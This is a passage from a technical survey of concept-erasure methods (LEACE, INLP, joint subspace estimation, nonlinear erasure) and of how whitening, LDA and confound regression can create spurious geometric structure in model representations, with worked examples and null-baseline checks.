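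Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the earlier reduction. This is probably because guardedness holds for the dataset as a whole. The averages for men and women coincide over all biographies but can still differ among nurses or among surgeons, and a refitted classifier can use those differences. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each of their classifiers on a single, randomly chosen profession.

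The second property was part of speech, with 18 categories such as noun and verb. In BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left part of speech partly readable, whereas LEACE deleted 17. Predictions worsened most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods suggest different places where BERT relies on part of speech. The LEACE result is more credible, because deleting almost half the space, as INLP did, could harm predictions for many reasons.

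The researchers then removed part of speech from every layer of several language models. They fitted each layer's edit on activations that had already passed through the edited earlier layers, since editing a layer changes the activations in all later ones. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an orthogonal projection that also equalises the class means. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

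| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech, and that SAL overstates how much. LEACE probably overstates it too. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE was higher than that of a predictor that ignores context, and losing only grammatical categories should not make a model worse than such a predictor. The random directions are also a weak control, because about 17 of them hold very little of the variance.

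The comparison with SAL involves two differences at once, because SAL's projection is orthogonal and also lacks the constant term that preserves the mean. Some of SAL's extra damage may therefore come from the missing constant, as with the damage that null-space projection does and mean ablation avoids. Adding the constant to SAL would separate the two effects.

### When the nuisance is correlated with something useful

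Removal is harder with all these methods when the nuisance is correlated with a property the researcher wants to keep. Suppose the activation is $x = (y,\,2z)$, where $y$ is the label to keep and $z$ is the nuisance. Each label is +1 or −1 equally often, and the two agree in 75% of samples.

Deleting the second coordinate leaves $y$ untouched. But $y$ still predicts $z$ correctly 75% of the time, so $z$ is not guarded.

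For LEACE, the class means are $(0.5,\,2)$ for $z=1$ and $(-0.5,\,-2)$ for $z=-1$. The 0.5 comes entirely from the correlation. The difference is $\delta = (1,4)$, the covariance matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$, and $w$ lies along the second axis. The edit subtracts $(0.5z,\,2z)$ and returns $(y-0.5z,\;0)$:

| $y$ | $z$ | Share of samples | First coordinate after deletion | First coordinate after LEACE |
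|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −1 | −0.5 |

The covariance of $y-0.5z$ with $z$ is $0.5-0.5=0$, so the label is linearly guarded. But the four values are all different, so anyone who knows them can determine $z$ without error. After plain deletion, $z$ could only be guessed. LEACE moved information about $z$ into a coordinate that used to encode only $y$, which is a case of confound leakage.

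A cutoff at 0 still predicts $z$ correctly in 75% of samples here. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression does minimise a convex loss, so it would give the coordinate a weight of zero and have an accuracy of 50%. A linear probe at chance after LEACE is therefore expected by construction, and is poor evidence that the property has gone.

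INLP does worse. With a least-squares classifier, it removes the second coordinate in the first round. In the second round, $y$ predicts $z$ 75% of the time, so INLP removes $y$ as well, leaving nothing.

If the labels are balanced so that $y$ and $z$ agree in half the samples, the difficulty disappears. The class means become $(0,\,\pm 2)$, both deletion and LEACE return $(y,\,0)$, and INLP stops after one round. Balancing the data used to fit the edit is often the simplest remedy if there are enough examples of the rarer combinations of $y$ and $z$.

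Results on real text follow this pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about race, inferred from dialect, from a classifier that predicts the sentiment of tweets. When each sentiment had equal shares of both dialects, accuracy barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75. When the shares were 80% and 20%, it fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some of that drop presumably came from losing dialect as a shortcut. But 0.67 is well below the 0.76 the classifier reached when dialect gave no help, so the edit probably destroyed information about sentiment too.

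### The criticism by Kumar and colleagues

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the problem is using a probe to find the concept. They prove that a probe may use other features even when the concept's own features already give perfect accuracy. Their result concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if it trains for long enough.

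An example with four equally common points shows the mechanism. The first coordinate is a useful feature and the second encodes the concept $z$. For $z=1$ the points are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, and for $z=-1$ they are $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$. The sign of the second coordinate always matches $z$, while the first coordinate is uncorrelated with $z$. A boundary based on the second coordinate alone has a margin of 1, set by $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The first coordinate also matches $z$ at those two points, so the max-margin probe weights both coordinates equally, which widens the margin to 1.41.

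Deleting the probe's direction turns the four points into $(0,0)$, $(-2,2)$, $(0,0)$ and $(2,-2)$. Half the points have lost the useful feature. The first coordinate also becomes correlated with $z$, so a downstream classifier that used only this coordinate now responds to the concept. A second round would move all four points to $(0,0)$. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first projection mixes the two kinds of feature, that later projections cannot undo this, and that enough projections can reduce the whole activation to zero.

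LEACE avoids this failure in the four-point case. The class means there are $(0,\pm2)$, so LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged. It still fails in the 75% example, where the labels are correlated.

Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. One task was to detect whether a sentence contains a number word, with sentence length as the nuisance. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50% at every level of correlation, faster when the correlation was stronger. Another task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the nuisance. Accuracy fell to chance in every case except the uncorrelated one.

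Someone using INLP would normally stop before accuracy falls that far, so the final accuracies exaggerate the practical harm. The results at the usual stopping point are more troubling. When length and number words agreed in 80% of examples and the researchers stopped as soon as the main task began to suffer, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had in the original classifier.

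This also undermines amnesic probing, a popular way of interpreting models in which researchers delete a concept and conclude that the model was using it if performance drops. Here performance dropped even in models that had never used the concept.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as removal. Kumar and colleagues want to remove the features that change when the concept changes. By that standard, deleting the second coordinate in the 75% example succeeds completely, and the remaining 75% accuracy reflects a fact about the data. The same deletion fails linear guardedness. LEACE satisfies linear guardedness but fails the first standard, because its output still changes when $z$ changes and $y$ stays fixed. A researcher who wants to know whether a geometric pattern survives without the nuisance usually needs the first standard, and one who must stop a later classifier from exploiting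 the nuisance needs at least linear guardedness.

### Estimating both properties together

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, responded by giving the algorithm labels for the useful property too. The algorithm fits a classifier for each property at the same time and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It repeats this to find further directions, and assigns a direction to the nuisance only if two statistical tests show that the direction predicts the nuisance better than a constant would and better than it predicts the useful property. In the 75% example, the two axes meet these requirements, so the method can delete the second axis and keep $y$ intact.

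They repeated the test with a classifier that had never learned to use the nuisance. BERT judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the nuisance was "!!" at the end of the second. Joint estimation was the only method that did not reduce accuracy, while INLP and LEACE reduced it more as the correlation rose. But when BERT had trained on data containing the nuisance, joint estimation did no better than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had made the two properties overlap.

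The method's main weakness is that it requires the directions to be perpendicular. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food overlapped heavily, so no perpendicular pair could match both. The method also does not guarantee linear guardedness, because it keeps any useful direction that predicts the nuisance.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes a later method that keeps the guarantee and adds a second condition to LEACE, that the covariance between the activations and the useful label must not change. In the 75% example this gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(y-0.5z)$ in both coordinates. The covariance with $y$ is 1, the same as in the first coordinate before the edit, whereas after LEACE it is 0.75.

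The output is still a multiple of $y-0.5z$, though, so it contains just as much information about $z$. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions once an unregularised linear classifier is retrained on the result. Differences in what these projections preserve can still matter when the network is frozen, because its later layers are not retrained after the edit.

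One can also remove a property only partially. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis et al., 2026) compares a model's representation with a second one built from expert-chosen features, and deletes only the directions whose correlation between the two exceeds a threshold. In the paper's toy example, exact erasure discards two useful factors because each has a correlation of 0.3 with something in the second representation. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 keeps them and still removes a factor with a correlation of 0.7. Using a threshold helps when the nuisance has many dimensions. A single binary label has only one shared direction, so the method would either delete what LEACE deletes or do nothing.

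### Nonlinear erasure

The values LEACE returned in the 75% example prevent only linear probes from predicting the label, and later layers of a network are not linear. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using a neural network as the probe and moving each activation along the probe's gradient, towards the surface where the probe gives both labels equal probability. The method still depends on a trained probe, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every such method has the failures they found.

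Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do without a probe. They learn an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same for every class, where LEACE matches only the means. With a similarity function $k$ that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

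where $a$ and $a'$ are projected activations from one class and $b$ and $b'$ from the other. The expression is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The researchers got better results by applying an orthogonal version of LEACE first, because the procedure alone had difficulty removing strong linear signals.

On the biographies, a neural network could identify gender from the original BERT vectors 99.4% of the time. With 150 dimensions left, this fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from guessing. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, a much larger drop than the two points lost with LEACE. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. Two earlier nonlinear methods left profession accuracy at 55.6% and 51.4%.

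Some of this loss is unavoidable. In the 75% example, the distribution along every direction differs between the two values of $z$, so a projection could hide $z$ completely only by deleting everything. Whatever the method, anyone who can read $y$ can guess $z$ with 75% accuracy, so hiding $z$ from every possible classifier means losing part of $y$. A researcher has to choose between losing some of $y$ and leaving some of $z$ readable, and the methods differ in which they do by default.

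| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it can destroy or leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | A direction | No component remains along that direction | Anything else along the direction; shifts the mean, which can disrupt a running network |
| Mean ablation | A direction and reference data | No variation remains along that direction; the reference mean stays the same | Anything else along the direction |
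| INLP | Nuisance labels | The last classifier trained does no better than guessing | Correlated properties, and eventually the whole activation; can mix features |
| LEACE | Nuisance labels | No linear classifier has a lower convex loss than a constant, on the distribution used for fitting | Mixes the nuisance into correlated features; leaves nonlinear information |
| Joint subspace estimation | Labels for the nuisance and the useful property | The directions assigned to the two properties are perpendicular | Leaves the nuisance predictable from the useful property; unreliable if their directions overlap |
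| Distribution matching | Nuisance labels and the number of dimensions to keep | If the match is exact, no classifier of any kind can recover the nuisance | Correlated properties, and much else if few dimensions remain |
| LDA | Labels for the concept under study, none for the nuisance | The best ratio of between-class to within-class variance on the fitted data | Everything outside at most $C-1$ directions for $C$ classes; keeps a nuisance that differs between classes |

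## Can removing a nuisance create structure that was not there?

LEACE can mix a nuisance into other features, as in the 75% example. Whitening, projections fitted to labels, and regression on a confound can even produce right angles, tight clusters or an accurate classifier from data that lack the relation a researcher is looking for.

### Whitening and hierarchies of concepts

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so that no dominant direction can swamp a similarity score. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used it to study how a model represents hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog. They worked with the rows of the unembedding matrix, and replaced the row $\gamma(y)$ of each token $y$ with

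$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

If the matching inverse transformation is applied to the final activations, the model's predictions do not change, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original angles to the whitened ones. Park and colleagues call the dot product in the whitened space a causal inner product. In theory, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular under this inner product.

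Their main theorem starts from what a concept vector should do. Adding the vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. For this to hold, all animal words must have the same dot product with the vector. With a suitable origin, all other words have a dot product of 0. It follows that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0,$$

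so the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular step. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner for each alternative.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a predecessor of Gemma-2-2b with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each with a variant of LDA. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy. Adding the step from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, although individual word pairs typically moved by about 1.2 in either direction.

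The right angles disappeared without whitening, which could mean either that whitening had corrected a distorted geometry or that it had produced the angles.

### The same shapes from nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2024 critique, favours the second explanation. The critics ran Park and colleagues' code, with the same settings, on categories that should not have this geometry. One set contained words for emotions such as joy and sadness. Another had five nonsense categories, the first of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

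The joy words scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values there. The nonsense categories looked as perpendicular as the animal categories had and formed the same simplices, the simplest polytopes (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four). Animal categories also formed polytopes when the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one.

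Their explanation begins with a model small enough for whitening to make the result exact. It has six dimensions and six tokens with vectors $a$ to $f$, which whitening turns into perpendicular vectors of equal length, say 1. Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ are "bleggs", the other three are "rubes", and $a$ is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then

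$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \frac{a+b+c}{3}\cdot\Big(a - \frac{a+b+c}{3}\Big) = \frac13 - \frac13 = 0.$$

The invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem whatever the model has learned. The critics add the vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2 here, but averages have the scale that Park and colleagues' definition requires. Park and colleagues also subtract the mean before whitening, so the six vectors form the corners of a regular simplex instead of being perpendicular, but the product is still 0.

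Whitening has this effect on any small sample. If $d+1$ or fewer points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the others, whitening makes them all equidistant. Any clusters disappear, and every such dataset of the same size has the same shape.

Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot do this to its whole vocabulary. But the abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls both findings, the nearly perpendicular concept vectors and the polytopes, "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The dot product of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions has mean 0 and variance $1/n$, so a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B. Concept vectors would therefore be almost perpendicular by default. Polytopes are also easy to get, because a random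 point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a few others.

### What Park and colleagues' baselines rule out

In an online reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has several.

Park also recalculated the emotion example, because the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. The cosine between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. It may be positive because the two vectors share a component for emotion in general. But this means we should not expect moving an activation away from sadness in this space to move it towards joy.

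One new baseline replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosines moved far from 0. This is also expected in high dimension, because an unrelated child vector $c$ and parent vector $p$ are roughly perpendicular, which makes $p \cdot (c-p)$ about $-\|p\|^2$. If $c$ and $p$ have equal length, the cosine between $p$ and $c-p$ is $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ argument therefore can't explain the right angles by itself, and something must connect each child to its parent.

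The connection could arise simply because the parent's word list includes the child's. Park and colleagues work this out in an appendix. Suppose the parent has $N$ words, including all of the child's, and all the word vectors are perpendicular to each other with squared length $d$. If $p$ and $c$ are the averages over the two lists, then $p \cdot c$ and $p \cdot p$ both equal $d/N$, so $p \cdot (c-p) = 0$. The bleggs are an example. Park and colleagues confirmed the effect by reassigning Gemma's token vectors to words at random, which still gave right angles. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made a related objection to both sides' plots, that the animal axis comes partly from mammal words, so mammal words will land in the expected corner whatever the model represents.

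To break this overlap, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the category's words. The cosines for the shuffled vectors then fell to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near 0. The appendix's arithmetic gives nearly the same figure for the shuffled vectors. With independent samples, $p \cdot c$ is still $d/N$ on average but $p \cdot p$ rises to $d/(0.7N)$, so the cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. The cosines for the real vectors probably stay near 0 because words in the same category share a large component, so the average over 70% of them is close to the average over all.

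This is good evidence that the geometry depends on what the words mean, but weaker evidence for a hierarchy. Suppose an arbitrary category combines mammals, vehicles and emotions, whose vectors $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The combined category's vector is $p = (c_1+c_2+c_3)/3$, which is perpendicular to $c_1-p$ because $p \cdot (c_1-p) = \tfrac13-\tfrac13 = 0$. Using 70% samples would change this result little, since each real category has a stable average. An arbitrary parent of real categories might therefore pass the same test, and Park and colleagues' baselines do not include one.

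They have better evidence for the categories themselves. They fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where a member of the category should score 1 and an unrelated word 0. The held-out words scored close to 1, but close to 0 with shuffled vectors. High dimension and overlapping word lists cannot account for this difference, so Gemma-2B's unembedding matrix does encode membership of many WordNet categories.

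The evidence for the polytopes is weaker. Park's reply does not dispute that random categories also form them. It defends them by arguing that words should concentrate at the corners, but in practice the words are somewhat dispersed.

Later work supports a position between the two. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but that it can arise from how often words appear near one another, even if concept directions are not exactly perpendicular. In word2vec embeddings, successive principal components split parts of the WordNet tree from the broadest categories to the narrowest, and the pattern extends to language models. The dispute also covers only part of a model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues studied the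 unembedding layer and single-token concepts. They regard the geometry of the internal layers as an open question.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the particular directions used in whitening matter. They tried to carry concept directions from one language to another by whitening each language's vectors and rotating one set onto the other. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, this method beat rotation without whitening 50.3% of the time. When they repeated the test with fake covariance matrices that had the true variances but random directions, the success rate was 51.0%. They suggest that any benefit came from damping high-variance directions, but both versions improved the average cosine by only about 0.001.

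### Projections fitted to labels

Whitening ignores labels. LDA uses them, and with few enough points it can produce clusters to match any labels at all.

Suppose the points $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in a plane are labelled A, and $(0,0)$ is labelled B. The dot product with $(1,4)$ is 4 for both A points and 0 for the B point. Along that direction the classes look compact and well separated, although in the plane $(0,1)$ is much closer to the B point than to the other A point. The same would work if any other two of the points shared a label, because projecting along the line through two points makes them coincide.

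The same is true of up to $d+1$ points $x_0, \ldots, x_m$ in general position in $d$ dimensions. The differences $x_i - x_0$ are then linearly independent, so one can choose freely where a linear map sends them. Let $t_i$ be the desired location of $x_i$. Choose a matrix $A$ with $A(x_i-x_0) = t_i-t_0$ for every $i$, and set $b = t_0 - Ax_0$. Then

$$Ax_i + b = t_i$$

for every point. If all members of a class have the same $t_i$, the variation within classes disappears. In Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, any labelling of up to 2,305 activations can separate perfectly on the fitted data, even if the labels come from a coin toss.

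Larger samples weaken the effect gradually. With two classes, LDA finds the same direction as a least-squares regression of the label on the activations. If the labels are random, a regression on $n$ examples explains on average $d/(n-1)$ of their variance. This is also the share of the variance along the LDA direction that lies between the classes. For Gemma-2-2b:

| Number of examples | Average between-class share with random labels |
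|---|---|
| 2,305 | 100% |
| 4,609 | 50% |
| 23,041 | 10% |

The trapezoids that Li and colleagues found with LDA are therefore weaker evidence if their sample was small. With only the 1,508 pairs of capitals and word forms, LDA could also separate arbitrary relation labels perfectly. With all of the roughly 21,800 pairs in the dataset, the chance share would be about 11% per direction on average. Reducing the activations to, say, 50 principal components before applying LDA also lowers the chance share, to 3% for 1,508 pairs, but the components with the most variance may be mainly nuisances.

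With small samples, the outcome also depends on how the software handles the within-class scatter matrix $S_W$, which then has no inverse. In the three-point example,

$$S_W = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and there are several ways around the problem:

| Treatment of $S_W$ | Direction | Position of $(4,0)$, class A | Position of $(0,1)$, class A | Position of $(0,0)$, class B |
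|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tiny constant to the diagonal | $(1,\,4)$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Add 1 to the diagonal | $(1,\,2.1)$ | 4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Add 100 to the diagonal | $(1,\,0.29)$ | 4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Use a pseudo-inverse | $(1,\,-0.25)$ | 4 | −0.25 | 0 |

A larger constant pulls the direction towards the difference between the class averages, and the artificial cluster disappears. A pseudo-inverse inverts $S_W$ only along directions in which the classes have some internal variation, so it ignores the one direction along which the A points coincide and puts the B point between them. Two researchers could therefore run LDA on the same small dataset and find either perfect clusters or none, depending on how they inverted $S_W$.

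Park and colleagues had this problem too, because some of their categories had only about 50 words. They used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix by an amount that depends on the data. The training words are still uninformative, because the formula scales each vector so that their projections average exactly 1 for any list of words. With shuffled vectors, the training words' projections still averaged 1, while those of the held-out words dropped to about 0.

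### Confound leakage

In medicine and neuroscience, researchers often remove confounds such as age from their data before training a classifier. The standard method, confound regression, predicts each feature from the confound by linear regression and subtracts the prediction. For a confound with two values, this amounts to subtracting each group's mean, much as Song and Zhong subtracted each position's mean.

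Accuracy normally falls after confound regression, because a confound usually helps a classifier, but sometimes accuracy rises. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, distinguish two possible reasons. Removing the confound may have revealed useful information that it was masking, or it may have leaked information about the confound into the features.

One study tested whether removing a nuisance can create structure by using the strongest possible confound, the target itself. Removing the target from the features should make it harder to predict. In one test, a small decision tree predicted which bank customers would take out a term deposit. After the removal, its AUROC on held-out customers rose from 0.75 to 0.98, even though the edited features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

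Hamdan and colleagues then shuffled each feature among the customers before the removal, so that the features no longer held any information about the target. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features without the removal and 0.99 with it, so the removal must have added that information.

Confound regression could create structure because the amount it subtracts from each example, including held-out ones, depends on that example's confound value. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other, so it is almost useless for telling the groups apart. Subtracting each group's average leaves values of −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second. Each value now occurs in only one group, so a decision tree with a few cutoffs can identify the group every time.

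Hamdan and colleagues simulated a perfectly balanced binary feature and found that removing the nuisance caused no leakage, with the AUROC staying at 0.50. When they unbalanced the feature slightly by swapping two values in each part of the data, the AUROC after removal was 1.00. Rounding has a similar effect. With a continuous target and a random feature rounded to one digit, removal raised $R^2$ from −0.08 to 0.70, but without rounding the feature remained useless.

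The shape of a feature's distribution can also cause leakage, through much larger shifts. Suppose half the values in one group are 0 and half are 4, while all the values in the other group are 4. A value of 4 could then come from either group. The group means are 2 and 4, so subtracting them moves the first group to −2 and 2 and the second to 0, and the groups no longer overlap. Hamdan and colleagues saw this pattern in a simplified dataset of house prices. They also generated 100 features unrelated to the target. After removal, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) reached an $R^2$ of 0.23 when the features had skewed distributions, but did no better than chance when the distributions were normal. The effect grew with the number of features, which is a concern for activations with thousands of dimensions.

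Removing the target is an artificial case, but ordinary confounds can leak too. In simulations where the confound had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with the target, Hamdan and colleagues found signs of leakage in five of ten benchmark datasets. They also tested the detection of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in 126 people from 6,016 features of their speech. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, raised it to 0.91. The classifier still reached 0.84 with shuffled features, so a clinic using it might largely be detecting depression.

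*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues, 2025) presents leakage as a risk in its own research, which used random forests to predict 66 measures of cognitive performance from 264 speech features.

The shuffling test can miss leakage. In one simulation, the feature and target were related only through the confound, and removing the confound raised $R^2$ from 0.29 to 0.42. Shuffling the feature made the improvement disappear, which would normally suggest that removal had revealed something real. But this leakage depended on the feature having a different distribution in each group, and the shuffling had mixed the groups. When Hamdan and colleagues shuffled only within groups, the same rise returned. A low score on shuffled features therefore does not rule out leakage, although a high score is good evidence of it.

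### Which geometric measures are exposed?

The rise in accuracy appeared only with nonlinear classifiers. Removing the target improved decision trees on eight of the ten benchmark datasets, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel on five. Logistic regression became less accurate, as the theorem behind LEACE implies it should, since subtracting each group's mean makes the group means equal on the fitted data.

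Hamdan and colleagues did not study language models or geometric measurements, so applying their results to either is an inference. This kind of leakage should not affect a linear probe for the removed property, or LDA with that property as its label, because the group averages no longer differ.

Nearest neighbours, clusters and silhouette scores depend on where individual points lie, so differences in the groups' shapes could affect them. In the example with values of 0 and 4, every point in the second group starts in the same place as half of the first group. After the subtraction, each point's nearest neighbours all come from its own group. A plot of principal components could also show this separation, with one group between two halves of the other.

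Tiny offsets like those between 0.50 and 0.48 should hardly change a distance, but they could matter for nonlinear probes. Many language models compute activations in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so subtracting a more precise mean from the activations could leave offsets that identify the group.

The risk also depends on whether the edit uses each example's label. Null-space projection, mean ablation and LEACE apply one fixed formula to every activation, so they cannot add information about the nuisance that the whole activation did not already contain. Confound regression and subtracting a mean for each position can add such information because they use the label.

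Subtracting a position mean can make unrelated tokens at the same position look similar. A mean computed from $C$ texts contains some random error, and subtracting it adds the same error to every new token at that position. If the tokens are otherwise unrelated and vary equally in all directions, two new tokens at the same position have an average cosine of about $1/(C+1)$. This is a noticeable 0.06 with 16 texts, but below 0.0002 with the 6,400 texts that Song and Zhong used.

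## Which checks separate revealed structure from manufactured structure?

A pattern that appears only after a removal step could come from the model or from the step itself. To find out which, researchers can compare the result with a null baseline, test it on new examples, check it against a criterion that played no part in the fitting, match the stimuli on the nuisance, or intervene on the running model. Each check generally rules out more than the one before it but also takes more work.

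### Null baselines

A null baseline is the score a method gives when there is nothing of interest to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In the paper's language-model example, a simple probe on the activations of BERT with random weights predicted, with some accuracy, whether each of 300 film-review sentences was positive or negative. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, so the probe probably relied on which words were present, since even random embeddings give each word its own vector. With random networks as the baseline, some apparent discoveries from probes disappeared and the other effects became much smaller.

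Testing a method on shuffled labels shows how well it separates arbitrary groups, and testing it on a random network shows how much of a result depends on training. Neither check rules out the possibility that the trained network encodes the nuisance instead of the concept.

The chance score also depends on the size of the models, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that the representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, even between text and image models. To test it, researchers run $n$ matching inputs, such as images and their captions, through two models and compare the activations, $X$ and $Y$, with a similarity score $s$.

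Gröger and colleagues calibrate the score by permutation. They shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and compute the score again. After $K$ shuffles, they sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take a high value from the list as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, $\tau$ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores. The calibrated score is

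$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\; 0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. If $\tau$ is 0.30, a raw score of 0.44 becomes 0.20, and any raw score up to 0.30 becomes 0.

Calibrating scores against shuffles corrects for two effects of model size, one from the number of dimensions $d$ and one from depth. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities among $n$ inputs, has a chance level that grows roughly as $d/n$. The share of $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Depth matters because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best match is higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to every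 layer and take the maximum again. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

A repeat of the original comparison used 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one set of activations onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Stronger language models agreed more with the vision models on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, since a version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances found no alignment after calibration. The results therefore still support convergence in neighbourhoods, but they remove most of the evidence for a shared global geometry.

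Permutation calibration assumes that under the null hypothesis any pairing of the rows is equally likely, so if several captions come from the same article, the shuffles have to preserve that grouping. Calibration also can't rule out a shared nuisance, because its null hypothesis is that the two sets of activations are completely unrelated. Two language models that both encode sentence length will share some neighbours for that reason alone, and shuffling destroys this agreement too, so the calibrated score stays above zero.

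### Held-out examples and unseen relations

Held-out data expose patterns that exist only in the fitted sample, as long as no step of the analysis has used those data. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) tried to predict from a sentence's embedding how many propositions, or minimal statements, human annotators would find in the sentence. In a pilot study, they whitened the embeddings of all 48 sentences, then predicted each sentence's count with a model fitted on the other 47. Whitening appeared to raise the correlation with the annotators' counts from 0.44 to 0.58 after an adjustment for sentence length. They retracted the pilot because the whitening had used the test sentences.

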